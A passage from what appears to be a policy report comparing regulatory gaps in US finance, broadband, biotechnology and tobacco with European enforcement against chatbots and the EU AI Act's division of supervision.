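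The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) could not adequately supervise AIG. In July 2007 its examiners took a limited look at AIG's swaps, judged the risk too small to measure, and postponed a closer review because they lacked time and staff. A week after the first look, Goldman Sachs sent AIG its first demand for collateral. The full review began ten days before AIG asked for a rescue and ended more than a month after the company failed. John Reich, a former OTS director, compared the agency to "a gnat on an elephant" and admitted, "I think we thought we could grow into that responsibility."

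Finn (2010), an OTS regional director, defended the agency in his testimony, *Statement of Michael E. Finn*. He argued that Congress had given the OTS power over parent companies in order to protect savings banks and their depositors, and that the European recognition added no new powers. He also listed criticisms that the agency had sent to AIG's board from 2006 onwards. His defence is only partly convincing, since the OTS had examined the swaps subsidiary and so must have thought it was entitled to. The agency's acting director had been blunter at a hearing in March 2009. LAist reported that he interrupted a Federal Reserve official, who was blaming the absence of anyone in charge, to say that the OTS should "raise their hand" and accept some responsibility. The OTS plainly failed one of the four conditions for supervision, which is having staff who can judge the risk.

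Closing the swaps gap would still have left AIG exposed to other dangers. Its insurance subsidiaries also lent out securities, took cash as collateral, and put much of that cash into mortgage bonds that then collapsed. This drained the group as well, even though those subsidiaries had state regulators. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission rejected the idea that regulators lacked power in general: "They had ample power in many arenas and they chose not to use it." Born gives the example of the Federal Reserve, which from 1994 could set lending rules for every mortgage lender in the country. Its staff and others warned it about bad loans, and no other agency stood in the way, but it still declined to act effectively.

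The $180 billion overstates the cost of the gap, because by the end of 2012 the government had recovered the money with a profit of about $23 billion. AIG's part in the panic of 2008 cost far more, but nobody can cleanly separate that cost from those of the housing crash and the failure of the investment bank Lehman Brothers. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission called the 2000 statute "a key turning point" on the way to the crisis. Born agrees in her own account, but she sat on the commission and had lost the argument in 1998, which gave her strong reason to think so.

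### The 2010 split

The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 closed the gap nine and a half years after Congress had opened it, but still divided swaps between two regulators. The CFTC received most swaps, and the SEC received those based on one security, one loan or a narrow group of securities. The two agencies share oversight of hybrids. For example, the SEC oversees a credit default swap on one company's debt, while the CFTC oversees a swap on a broad index of companies. Congress also abolished the OTS and, as Hamilton (2010) noted, preserved the federal energy regulator's power over market manipulation.

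The act's most useful change may have been to require dealers to report all over-the-counter derivatives to central repositories, a rule described in the Congressional Research Service's *Derivatives Regulation and Legislation Through the 111th Congress*. In 1998 and again in 2008, regulators had found out who owed what to whom only once each crisis was under way.

Splitting oversight of swap dealers between the CFTC and the SEC did slow it down. Swap dealers began registering with the CFTC at the end of 2012, but their counterparts under the SEC did not register until 2021. New products also continue to fall on the boundary between the two agencies' jurisdictions. *Introduction to Derivatives and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission* (Miller, 2025) lists what role, if any, the CFTC should have in regulating cryptocurrency as a question Congress might take up.

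### Broadband: a gap made by one phrase

In October 2014 the FTC sued AT&T Mobility for selling customers "unlimited" data plans and then drastically slowing their connections once they passed a monthly threshold. This was an ordinary deception case, except that the FTC's statute excludes common carriers, companies that must serve the public on equal terms.

AT&T was a common carrier when it carried phone calls, but mobile data did not count as a common carrier service when the slowdowns began. The case therefore depended on whether the exclusion for common carriers covers an activity or a company's status. If it covers an activity, the FTC could sue over data but not over calls. If it covers status, a company that carries any calls is exempt from the FTC's authority in everything it does.

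A trial judge chose the first reading in 2015, but in August 2016 a three-judge panel of the federal appeals court for the western states chose the second. The panel's reading left a gap in oversight, because the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) can treat a company as a common carrier only to the extent that it provides telecommunications services. Suppose a phone company also sells home alarms and lies about them. On the panel's reading, the FTC could not act because the seller was a carrier, and the FCC's powers over carriers would not apply because an alarm is not a telecommunications service. A large internet company might have bought a small phone company and claimed the same protection for its whole business.

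The FCC supported the FTC when the case went to a larger group of judges, even though the panel's ruling had weakened the FTC, its rival. The court agreed in May 2017 to rehear the case, which meant the panel's ruling no longer counted as precedent, and in February 2018 eleven judges unanimously adopted the activity reading. The FCC had made broadband a common carrier service in 2015 but voted in December 2017 to reverse that. If the panel's ruling had stood, the FTC could not have taken back oversight of broadband from the FCC where the provider also carried phone calls.

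The gap was binding law for about eight months, and only in the western states. The direct harm was mostly delay. AT&T settled for $60 million in 2019, five years after the FTC sued. No one has shown that a company used those eight months to cheat its customers.

### Biotechnology: old triggers, new organisms

In 1986 the White House published the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology. Officials had concluded that genetically engineered organisms needed no new statute because existing agencies could regulate each product based on what it was and did, regardless of how it was made. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would oversee food and drugs, the EPA would oversee pesticides and new industrial microbes, and the Department of Agriculture would handle threats to crops and livestock. Of the four cases, this one most resembles what many governments have chosen for AI.

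Relying on existing agencies works only if each new organism falls under some agency's rules. The Department of Agriculture used its power over plant pests, so its 1987 rules applied mainly to organisms engineered with material from a pest. For years these rules happened to cover nearly every engineered crop, because scientists usually carried new genes into plants with *Agrobacterium*, a soil bacterium that causes tumours in plants and therefore counts as a pest. A developer who shot the same gene into the same plant on tiny metal particles could avoid the rules, although the risk in the field might be identical.

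Gene editing widened this gap. A plant scientist at Pennsylvania State University used CRISPR to delete a few letters of DNA from a white button mushroom so that it browned more slowly. In April 2016 the Department of Agriculture confirmed that the mushroom needed no review under the pest rules, since it contained no pest DNA. It was not a pesticide, so the EPA had no authority over it either. The FDA offered developers a voluntary consultation and could act against unsafe food once it was on sale, but no agency had to approve the mushroom beforehand.

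The GloFish, an aquarium zebrafish that glows because of a gene from a marine animal, escaped review for a different reason. The FDA arguably had power over the fish, because it regards DNA inserted into an animal as a kind of animal drug, but in December 2003 it announced that it found "no reason to regulate these particular fish". Nobody eats them, and the FDA saw no evidence that they threatened the environment more than ordinary zebrafish. Campaigners sued, and in 2006 a federal court held that the decision was the FDA's alone. California's own rules kept the fish out of its shops for about a decade.

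In 2020 the Department of Agriculture replaced its pest trigger with rules based more on an organism's new traits, but a federal court struck them down in December 2024, which restored the older trigger. The gap has therefore been open, on and off, since the 1980s. Known harm is slight, which may mean that the organisms were safe or that nobody was required to look closely. Biologists reported in 2022 that glowing zebrafish had escaped from fish farms in Brazil and were breeding in streams, with unclear effects on native species.

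### Tobacco: nine years without a regulator for the product

The FDA reversed its position on tobacco in 1996. Its statute's definition of a drug includes products intended to affect the structure or function of the body, and the agency had gathered evidence that manufacturers knew what nicotine does and designed cigarettes to deliver it. On that basis it issued a rule restricting sales and advertising to minors, hoping to halve teenage smoking within seven years.

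Tobacco manufacturers sued, and in March 2000 the Supreme Court ruled against the FDA by five votes to four in *FDA v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp*. The majority reasoned that the FDA must keep unsafe drugs and devices off the market, so it would have to ban cigarettes because it could never find them safe. But since 1965 Congress had passed six statutes on tobacco and health, all on the assumption that cigarettes would stay legal, while the FDA was saying it had no authority over tobacco. The majority concluded that Congress could not have meant to give the FDA this power. The dissenting justices thought the definition of a drug plainly covered nicotine.

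The FTC still policed tobacco advertising, the Treasury still collected taxes, and the states had won marketing limits in a 1998 settlement with the manufacturers. But no federal agency could control what went into a cigarette, such as the amount of nicotine. This gap lasted until June 2009, when Congress gave the FDA explicit authority and required it to reissue much of the 1996 rule. The new statute also resolved the majority's main objection by forbidding the FDA to ban cigarettes outright, and it charges manufacturers fees to fund the FDA's work.

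Smoking killed more than 400,000 Americans a year in this period, but that figure doesn't measure the harm caused by the gap in oversight. Even without FDA regulation, the share of high school students who smoked fell from about 35% in 1999 to just under 20% in 2009, as taxes rose and the states' settlement took effect. It might have fallen faster with the rule in force, but how much faster is unknown.

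### Which gaps did rivalry cause?

| Case | What went uncovered | How long | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-stock futures | Nothing directly, since trading was illegal | 1980s to 2000 | A settlement between rivals |
| Swaps | Dealers outside banking and securities regulation | 2000 to 2010 | Political choice, helped by rivalry |
| AIG as a group | In practice, the risk in its swaps | 2000 to 2008 | A weak supervisor that had sought the role |
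| Phone companies' other businesses | Deception, in the western states | About eight months | Statutory wording |
| Gene-edited mushroom | Review before release | From 2016 | Wording of the pest rules |
| GloFish | Federal review of any kind | From 2003 | The FDA's own choice |
| Cigarettes | What went into the product | 2000 to 2009 | Wording as the court read it, then slow politics |

Rivalry alone explains little of what went unsupervised. When the SEC and the CFTC each claimed authority over the same certificate, the dispute led to lawsuits and bans. Investors lost some choice, but neither agency was neglecting a danger. This fits the view that agencies compete for work they can do and get credit for.

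The swaps case is harder to classify. The dispute over jurisdiction was real, and joint opposition from the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the SEC must have made it easier for Congress to block the CFTC. But those agencies had no plan to regulate swaps themselves, Greenspan opposed such regulation on principle, and the industry lobbied hard against it. Robert Rubin, the Treasury secretary who signed the 1998 statement, later told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that he had shared Born's views but that the industry's opposition was insurmountable. His account may be self-serving, since he gave it after the crash, but if it is even half true, the CFTC would probably have lost even without rival agencies.

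Rivalry did more harm where companies could choose their regulator. A lender picked its federal supervisor by picking what type of bank to be, and AIG came under the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) by owning a tiny savings bank. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission called the result "a race to the weakest supervisor". It also found that the OTS and another federal bank regulator, caught up in turf wars, prevented the states from reining in abusive mortgage lending.

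The other gaps arose without any conflict between agencies. The FCC and the FTC were on the same side in the AT&T case, and no other agency was competing with the FDA to regulate cigarettes. In both cases, as with the mushroom, the trigger for oversight had been written for something else. Better relations between agencies could not have helped, because none of them had the necessary power.

How long a gap lasted seems to have depended on who could close it. Judges created the broadband gap through their reading of a phrase, and other judges closed it within eighteen months by reading the phrase differently. Only Congress could close the swaps and tobacco gaps, and it took more than nine years to close each one, although everyone involved knew about them.

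### How far do four cases go?

People remember these conflicts because they ended in a famous ruling or a disaster. If two agencies quietly divided a new product between them and missed nothing, there would be no inquiry to record it. The cases therefore show that gaps in supervision happen, how they arise, and that they can persist for years after public warnings, but not how often divided jurisdiction leads to one.

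These cases are also all American. Courts in the United States have unusual power to redraw an agency's boundaries, and separate committees of Congress defend the SEC and the CFTC. Britain offers a partial comparison. By 2000 it had put securities and futures under a single regulator and, as GAO noted, it did not ban single-stock futures. That suggests the American ban came from the divided structure. But Gensler (2010), who chaired the CFTC at the time, knew of no major country that had directly regulated over-the-counter derivatives before the crisis, and AIG ran much of its swaps business from London. Britain's merger had removed the boundary between regulators, but it had not made anyone supervise the swaps. This is weak evidence, because it is one comparison and Gensler was arguing for new American rules, but it suggests that merging agencies does not close gaps by itself.

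The cases also differ from AI in how easily regulators could measure what they oversaw, which matters for capability risk. Regulators in 1998 could count the swaps on a dealer's books if they asked for them, and chemists could measure the nicotine in a cigarette. A regulator that gained power over an AI model would still have to find out what the model can do, which is a harder task than the one the OTS failed at.

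## How did European data protection, consumer and competition authorities reach AI before the AI Act?

European authorities began opening cases about chatbots under existing laws in early 2023, more than a year before the EU adopted the AI Act, and continued as the act took effect in stages. A regulator that wants authority over a new product can do this without waiting for a legislature to assign it. If the company complies or settles, the regulator gains a precedent, experienced staff and a claim to the subject that later lawmakers must take into account. In Italy, where the record is unusually full, the data protection, competition and communications regulators all claimed power over chatbots, and two of them disagreed about what a chatbot is.

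### The order that stopped ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, opened an inquiry after the press reported the bug, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). Ten days after the leak, the Garante used its GDPR power to limit processing and ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the data of users in Italy. Italian procedure lets the Garante's president issue an urgent order alone, but, as Il Foglio (2023) pointed out, the order would lapse unless the full four-member board confirmed it within a month.

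In the statement that VareseNews (2023) reprinted, the Garante went well beyond the leak, objecting above all that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting people's data to train its models and had not told them. It also complained that ChatGPT could give false information about people and that nothing kept children away from unsuitable answers. In February the Garante had issued a similar order against Replika, an AI companion app, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people.

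OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and offered to cooperate, the European Audiovisual Observatory reported. In April the Garante announced in the notice *ChatGPT* that it would suspend its order if the company met a list of demands by the end of the month. The service returned on time with fuller privacy notices, a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training, and a question about the user's age. The Garante had secured these changes in about a month without an AI statute. Il Foglio concluded that Europe already had a regulation of AI in its data protection law.

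### How Italy lost the fine

The investigation continued, and in November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) calls it the first fine for generative AI under the GDPR. The Garante found that OpenAI had failed to report the leak to it, trained models without a legal basis, informed users poorly, had no system for checking their ages, and never ran an information campaign the Garante had ordered in 2023. It ordered a new six-month campaign on Italian radio and television, in newspapers and online.

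On 18 March 2026 the Court of Rome annulled the whole decision without considering whether any of the charges was true. It ruled that by November 2024 the case was under Ireland's jurisdiction.

Under the GDPR's "one-stop-shop", a company that handles data across borders answers to a lead authority, the one in the EU country where it has its main establishment. A company with no main establishment in the EU can face every national authority at once. OpenAI had no European establishment when ChatGPT launched. It incorporated an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, four days after the leak, and the Irish authority formally recognised it on 15 February 2024. The Garante had already served its charges that January. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's EUR15m fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) notes that the court made no finding about why OpenAI chose that moment to incorporate.

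The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that had ended before February 2024, and it sent Ireland only the material on those that were continuing. *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (ADVANT Nctm, 2026) explains why the judge disagreed. Under a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless a final decision has already been adopted. Separating finished violations from continuing ones would also force a court to examine the merits before it could determine which authority had jurisdiction. Other national authorities with open files on OpenAI had sent them to Ireland, and only Italy had continued with its own case. The judge nevertheless thought the question new enough to split the legal costs.

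Whether OpenAI broke the law is therefore still undecided, and the court set no deadline for the Irish authority to decide. Critics have long accused the authority of being slow and lenient with large technology companies. In 2021 it fined WhatsApp €225 million, but only after the European Data Protection Board made it raise the amount.

The judgment did not remove the power of any authority concerned under the GDPR to take urgent provisional measures on its own territory for up to three months, even when another country's authority leads. The Garante could therefore still stop a chatbot much as it stopped ChatGPT in 2023, but if the company has a recognised establishment elsewhere in the EU, the Garante would normally have to leave any fine to another authority.

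### DeepSeek: a block, then a warning label

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had no establishment in the EU when its chatbot became popular in January 2025, so the Garante did not need to defer to another data protection authority. On 28 January it asked what data the chatbot collected and where the company stored it. The two firms behind DeepSeek replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the Garante opened an investigation and used the same GDPR power as in 2023 to order them to stop processing the data of users in Italy.

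Nine weeks later another Italian authority, the AGCM, which enforces both competition and consumer law, opened a case on the same chatbot. It relied on the Italian Consumer Code's ban on unfair and misleading commercial practices. Its concern was "hallucinations", false or invented statements that a model presents as fact. AGCOM's *Delibera n. 273/25/CONS* (2025), a decision by Italy's communications regulator, reproduces the charges. The chat window carried only a short notice in English, "AI-generated, for reference only", even when the user wrote in Italian and got an Italian answer. No warning appeared on the home page or at registration and login. DeepSeek acknowledged that answers might contain errors only in its terms of use, which were in English and linked at the very bottom of the home page.

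To bring a consumer case, the AGCM had to identify a commercial decision that the missing warning might distort. It cited the user's choice of DeepSeek over a rival chatbot, and any later decisions about health, money or a legal problem that the user made believing the answers were reliable. This is ordinary consumer law, which would apply in much the same way to an unreliable encyclopaedia.

The AGCM closed the DeepSeek case in December 2025 by accepting binding commitments. In 2026 it closed two similar cases against Mistral, a French developer, and NOVA AI, a Turkish service that gives users access to other companies' chatbots. According to AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* (2026), the companies added permanent warnings in Italian below the chat window and clearer information before purchase or registration. DeepSeek also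 promised to invest in technology to reduce hallucinations. The AGCM found no infringement and imposed no fine. According to The Next Web's *Italy’s antitrust authority closes probes into DeepSeek, Mistral, and Nova AI*, if a company breaks its commitments, the AGCM can reopen the case and fine it up to about $11.6 million.

By settling, the AGCM also avoided a court test of its jurisdiction. Mistral had argued that Italian consumer law did not apply to its chatbot, Le Chat, before 29 May 2025, when it began promoting the service in Italy with a telecom company. It also argued that everyone knows chatbots make mistakes. Mistral then signed the commitments, so no court ruled on either argument. OpenAI went to court over jurisdiction and won, which suggests that an agency's authority over a new area is more secure when it accepts a modest settlement than when it imposes a large fine.

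The two DeepSeek cases are hard to reconcile. The Garante had ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, while the AGCM negotiated the wording that Italian users would see when entering their data. Each authority could defend its decision under its own statute. But the commitments the AGCM negotiated make sense only if people in Italy could still use the chatbot, so the Garante's order can't have been very effective.

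### Two regulators argue over what a chatbot is

When an unfair practice spreads over the internet, Italian law requires the AGCM to ask the communications regulator, AGCOM, for an opinion. In November 2025, AGCOM refused to give one on DeepSeek because it considered the case its own. AGCOM is Italy's coordinator for the Digital Services Act, an EU law on "intermediary services" such as platforms that host or transmit other people's content. DeepSeek searches many websites and condenses what it finds into one answer, so in AGCOM's view it works as a search engine and falls under that act. AGCOM relied on the preamble of the AI Act, which gives a chatbot that searches the web as an example of an AI system that may be provided as an intermediary service.

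AGCOM had made the same claim about Mistral, and the AGCM answered it in its Mistral decision. AGCM (2026) describes an experiment on 15 January in which officials typed "Ciao, come stai?" ("Hi, how are you?") into Google and Le Chat. Google returned results about a song with almost the same title by the singer Dalida, while Le Chat replied that it was very well and asked how the user was. Le Chat also explained Pythagoras' theorem without searching the web. The AGCM concluded that search is an optional function that the user can switch off, and that a chatbot that also writes poems and code is more than a search engine.

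Its legal arguments were stronger than its experiment. The Digital Services Act defines a search engine as a type of intermediary service, so AGCOM first had to show that Le Chat transmits, temporarily stores or hosts other people's information, but it had not tried to. The passage in the AI Act says only that AI systems "may" be such services. The Consumer Code also gives the AGCM exclusive power over unfair commercial practices, even in sectors with their own regulator, unless the sector's rules are incompatible with consumer law.

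AGCOM kept its position in *Delibera n. 80/26/CONS* (2026), where it repeated the search engine argument almost word for word for NOVA AI and again called for a new agreement with the AGCM on who does what. In both decisions AGCOM reserved the right to act under the Digital Services Act, but opened no case. Two regulators wanted jurisdiction over missing warnings, which are easy to prove and to explain to the public. This is close to what Wilson's account of turf would predict.

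### Meta AI in WhatsApp

The AGCM's other chatbot case used competition law. In March 2025 Meta added its assistant, Meta AI, to WhatsApp, which it owns. That July the AGCM opened an investigation under Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which prohibits abuse of a dominant position. According to *The Italian Competition Authority launches investigation into Meta*, the AGCM's theory was that Meta might be "imposing" the assistant on people who had come to the app to send messages.

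In October Meta went further and changed the terms for businesses connecting to WhatsApp so that they excluded rival chatbots altogether. The AGCM widened its case in November. By 24 December it had ordered Meta to suspend the new terms during the investigation (AGCM, *Meta AI*, 2025). The order was an interim measure, a temporary remedy for conduct that looks unlawful and may do irreparable damage before the authority finishes investigating.

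The European Commission had meanwhile opened its own investigation for the rest of the European Economic Area, and in April 2026 it extended the case to Italy. National authorities cannot apply Article 102 to conduct that the Commission has taken up, so the AGCM dropped its case (Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor, *Meta*, 8 June 2026). On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to give rival assistants free access to WhatsApp again. Meta had readmitted them in March for a fee, but the Commission considered the fee equivalent to a ban (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). Meta called the order "regulatory overreach" and said it would appeal (Chan, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*, 2026). The order runs until the investigation ends or until June 2029.

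Italy lost this case to a European authority, as it lost the OpenAI fine, but this handover worked because the two competition authorities had coordinated from the start and the Commission had its own order ready. In the OpenAI case, the Garante had refused to hand over most of its case, and the court's ruling left Ireland to decide what to do with the rest.

### When a competition authority needs data protection law

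In July 2023, in *Meta Platforms v. Bundeskartellamt* (case C-252/21), the EU's Court of Justice dealt with a question these disputes left open, namely what should happen when one agency needs to apply another agency's law. The Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, had found in 2019 that Facebook abused its dominance by making users accept terms that let it combine their Facebook data with data from its other services and outside websites. It reached this finding partly because it considered the terms a violation of the GDPR. Meta objected that only data protection authorities may decide that.

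The court agreed with the Bundeskartellamt on the principle. Access to personal data has become an important part of how digital companies compete, so a competition authority that had to ignore data protection rules would misjudge the market. The GDPR does not say how the two kinds of authority should cooperate, so the court relied on the duty of sincere cooperation, a general rule in the EU treaties that requires public bodies to help one another and not undermine one another's work.

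Suppose the AGCM suspected a dominant messaging company of abusing its position by training a chatbot on private messages. The court's procedure would run like this:

1. The AGCM asks whether it needs to find a GDPR breach in order to establish the abuse. If it doesn't, it leaves the GDPR alone.
2. If it does, it checks whether the Garante, the company's lead authority or the Court of Justice has already ruled on this conduct or something similar. It may not contradict such a ruling, though it can draw its own conclusions under competition law.
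3. It must consult the data protection authorities if the scope of an earlier ruling is unclear, if they are investigating the same conduct, or if nobody is investigating but it suspects a breach itself. It may have to wait for their decision.
4. The data protection authority must respond within a reasonable time, with any information that could settle the doubt or with notice of what it plans to do.
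5. If it raises no objection, or does not reply in time, the AGCM may go ahead.

Even then the AGCM would only be deciding a competition case. It would not become an enforcer of the GDPR. The Bundeskartellamt had in fact contacted the German and Irish data protection authorities in 2018, before its decision, and none was investigating the same facts or objected. Meta withdrew its appeal in 2024 after changing how it asks for consent. (India's competition authority has also acted against WhatsApp's data sharing.)

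The last step prevents a regulator that does not respond from blocking an active one, which is the most useful part of the judgment for anyone worried about neglect. But the duty to cooperate applies only when an authority wants to act, so it does not help if neither the AGCM nor the Garante is interested in a problem.

### What the authorities examined

| Case | Legal basis | Outcome | What the authority asked about the AI |
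|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT order, 2023 | GDPR | Service suspended, then restored with changes | Whose data trained it, what users were told, whether children could use it |
| ChatGPT fine, 2024 | GDPR | Annulled in 2026, merits undecided | The same, and whether OpenAI reported the leak |
| DeepSeek block, 2025 | GDPR | Order to stop processing Italian users' data | What data it collects and where they go |
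| DeepSeek, Mistral and NOVA AI, 2025–26 | Consumer Code | Binding commitments, no infringement found | Whether users knew it could be wrong |
| Meta AI, 2025–26 | Article 102 | Interim order, then transfer to the Commission | Whether rivals could reach WhatsApp's users |

None of these cases assessed dangerous capabilities, such as whether ChatGPT could help write malicious software or whether DeepSeek would give instructions for a weapon. Finding that they did would not have changed any of the charges.

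The hallucination cases came nearest to addressing the model itself, because making things up is a property of the model. Yet the charges did not depend on how often any model hallucinated. As evidence that DeepSeek makes errors, the AGCM relied on the company's own terms of use. For NOVA AI, it relied on the error warnings that the underlying chatbots give their users. The main remedy was a sentence under the chat window. DeepSeek also promised to invest in reducing hallucinations, which does concern the model, but the AGCM's announcement includes no error rate that the company has to achieve. The "Ciao, come stai?" experiment tested a chatbot's behaviour, but its purpose was to decide which regulator should have the case.

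The children's cases are also a partial exception. In the Replika and ChatGPT orders, the Garante was concerned about output, specifically what the chatbot might tell a child. Its remedy was to check users' ages, which would not change the replies the model gave adults.

The WhatsApp orders would, if anything, give more people access to more general-purpose assistants. The Commission had no reason under Article 102 to ask whether a readmitted assistant was safe.

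The authorities had strong enforcement powers. The Garante could order a chatbot taken offline within days, which is about as much power as a safety regulator could want, but it could do so only for a breach of data protection law.

### Was this better than waiting?

The best defence of the Italian authorities is that nobody else was going to act in March 2023. Lawmakers were still negotiating the AI Act, and the AI Office did not exist. Razzante (2023), in *Intelligenza artificiale, dal Garante un altolà opportuno*, welcomed the ChatGPT order within days as a timely halt. The results partly support this defence, since OpenAI accepted within a month that it owed Italian users an explanation and a way to object. A Commission official would probably defend the WhatsApp interim order in the same way, because rivals might have given up long before a final decision. That order was only the second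 interim order the Commission had issued under its current competition rules.

Critics reply that such enforcement is erratic. A lawyer advising a chatbot company in 2023 could hardly have predicted that a display bug would lead to a national shutdown, or that Italy would act alone. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) sums up the European record in its subtitle as "A Lot of Noise, One Fine, Zero Survivors". That count omits the €5 million fine that the Garante imposed on Replika's maker in 2025, but the complaint is fair for ChatGPT. After three years, one fine and one annulment, developers still have no ruling on the most important charge, that OpenAI had no legal basis for its training.

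The AGCM's cases look less arbitrary, because it seems to have pursued companies that did not warn their users about hallucination, which affects every chatbot. In its charges against NOVA AI, the AGCM noted that the large chatbots behind that service already warned their users. It also asked all three providers, one Chinese, one French and one Turkish, for much the same thing, so its choice of companies need not mean that it went after foreigners or small firms.

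For privacy and consumer information, acting early was probably better than waiting, even though the authorities did it unevenly. That argument does not apply to capability risk, which the early cases did nothing to check. They may even have given false reassurance, since someone reading the headlines in 2023 could easily have believed that Italy had examined ChatGPT and found it safe enough to return.

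In 2025, Italy chose its digital and cybersecurity agencies as its main authorities for the AI Act, even though the Garante and the AGCM had taken enforcement action first.

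## How does the EU AI Act divide supervision?

The AI Act lets each government choose most of its own AI authorities, which is why Italy could pass over the Garante and the AGCM. The act restricts that choice for some sensitive uses, and it puts the AI Office in Brussels in charge of general-purpose models and some of the systems that run on them.

The act divides supervision according to its categories of risk. Among AI systems, the heaviest duties apply to those classed as "high-risk", which fall into two groups. Annex I covers AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, and Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as hiring, policing and border control. General-purpose models are subject to separate duties. In *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a research note for the European Parliament, Marcelin (2026) describes the result as a hybrid in which national authorities enforce the rules on systems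 and the Commission enforces those on models.

### National authorities and their defaults

*Article 70*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026, requires each country to name at least one notifying authority and one market surveillance authority. The notifying authority approves and monitors the organisations that certify high-risk systems before sale. The market surveillance authority checks systems already on the market. One body can do both jobs. Each country also picks a market surveillance authority as its single point of contact. All these authorities must be independent and have enough permanent staff with an in-depth understanding of subjects including AI, cybersecurity, data protection and fundamental rights. Countries had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025, but many missed the deadline.

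For some high-risk systems, *Article 74*, in the European Commission's text, sets a default supervisor:

- **Regulated products.** The authority that already checks medical devices, for instance, also checks the AI in them. A government may choose another body if it ensures coordination with the first.
- **Finance.** A bank's financial supervisor oversees AI that the bank uses in direct connection with its financial services. Governments may depart from this too, on the same condition.
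- **Law enforcement, migration, courts and elections.** The supervisor must be the data protection authority or another body that meets the same legal conditions.
- **EU institutions.** The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions, supervises the AI they use. The only exception is the Court of Justice when it is judging cases.

National governments choose which market surveillance authority oversees other Annex III uses, including hiring and education. Cars, aircraft and, since July 2026, machinery fall mainly under their own safety laws, and only a few provisions of the AI Act apply to them.

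A market surveillance authority can demand full access to a high-risk system's documentation and to the data its provider used to train and test it. The authority can see the source code only if it needs the code to judge compliance and has exhausted other tests or found them insufficient.

Article 77 covers bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies and data protection authorities. These bodies could previously demand AI Act documentation directly from companies. Under the amended text, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces as *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they ask the market surveillance authority instead. That authority must get the documents from the company if necessary. The bodies keep any power they have under other laws to question companies directly.

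### The AI Office and general-purpose models

Only the Commission, acting through the AI Office, can enforce the act's rules on general-purpose models. This applies wherever in Europe the developer has its headquarters, so the kind of dispute that led to Italy losing its fine against OpenAI cannot arise.

Developers have had duties under these rules since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news service Yicai, the AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate a model, order corrective measures and impose fines. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesman as saying in September that the Commission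 could also restrict, withdraw or recall a model "in extreme cases".

All providers of general-purpose models have to document them, although the act exempts some open-source releases from part of this. Models with "systemic risk" carry extra duties. The act presumes such risk when training takes more than 10^25 computing operations, and the Commission can designate other models. Under Article 55, their providers must:

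- test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce the systemic risks it could create in the EU
- report serious incidents
- protect the model and the computers that hold it against attack.

These duties address capability risk more directly than anything in the older statutes, because they apply to the model itself. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal questions on 24 August and also asked providers of systemic-risk models about Article 55. The law provides for "adequate resources" for the office but gives no figure. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff days before the powers began.

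### What the Digital Omnibus moved to Brussels

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, also gave the AI Office exclusive power over two kinds of system. The European Commission's consolidated text includes the change in *Article 75*. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the original wording in *Article 75 Mutual Assistance, Market Surveillance and Control of General-Purpose AI Systems*.

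| | Original act, 2024 | Commission's proposal, November 2025 | Law since 27 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System and model from the same provider | AI Office may supervise; exclusivity not mentioned | AI Office only | AI Office only |
| System and model from different companies in one group | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | AI Office only |
| System that is, or is part of, a very large platform or search engine | Not mentioned | AI Office only | AI Office only |
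| Exceptions for systems built on the provider's own model | None listed | Regulated products | Regulated products, critical infrastructure, the courts, and some systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions |

ChatGPT belongs in the first row because OpenAI makes both the model and the chatbot. A platform or search engine is "very large" if the Commission has designated it as such under the Digital Services Act, which it can do once the service reaches 45 million monthly users in the EU.

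The AI Office's exclusive power covers a system's provider, but it covers a business that uses the system only if that business is the provider or belongs to the provider's corporate group. If a law firm uses ChatGPT, for example, the AI Office supervises OpenAI, while the national authority supervises the law firm.

The exception for police and border authorities is awkwardly drafted. It applies to systems "provided by" them, so a system that a large AI developer builds on its own model and sells to the police seems to fall outside it. The AI Office would then supervise the developer, and a national authority would supervise the police. The clause also refers to a paragraph of Article 74 that deals only with financial institutions, so it is unclear how much of the clause applies to police.

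For the systems it supervises, the AI Office has all the powers of a market surveillance authority. It can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, order access to a system and make a company's promises binding. Reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems on its list go to the office first. Before the office withdraws a system from a national market, it must notify that country's authority.

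### Reasons, objections and new dates

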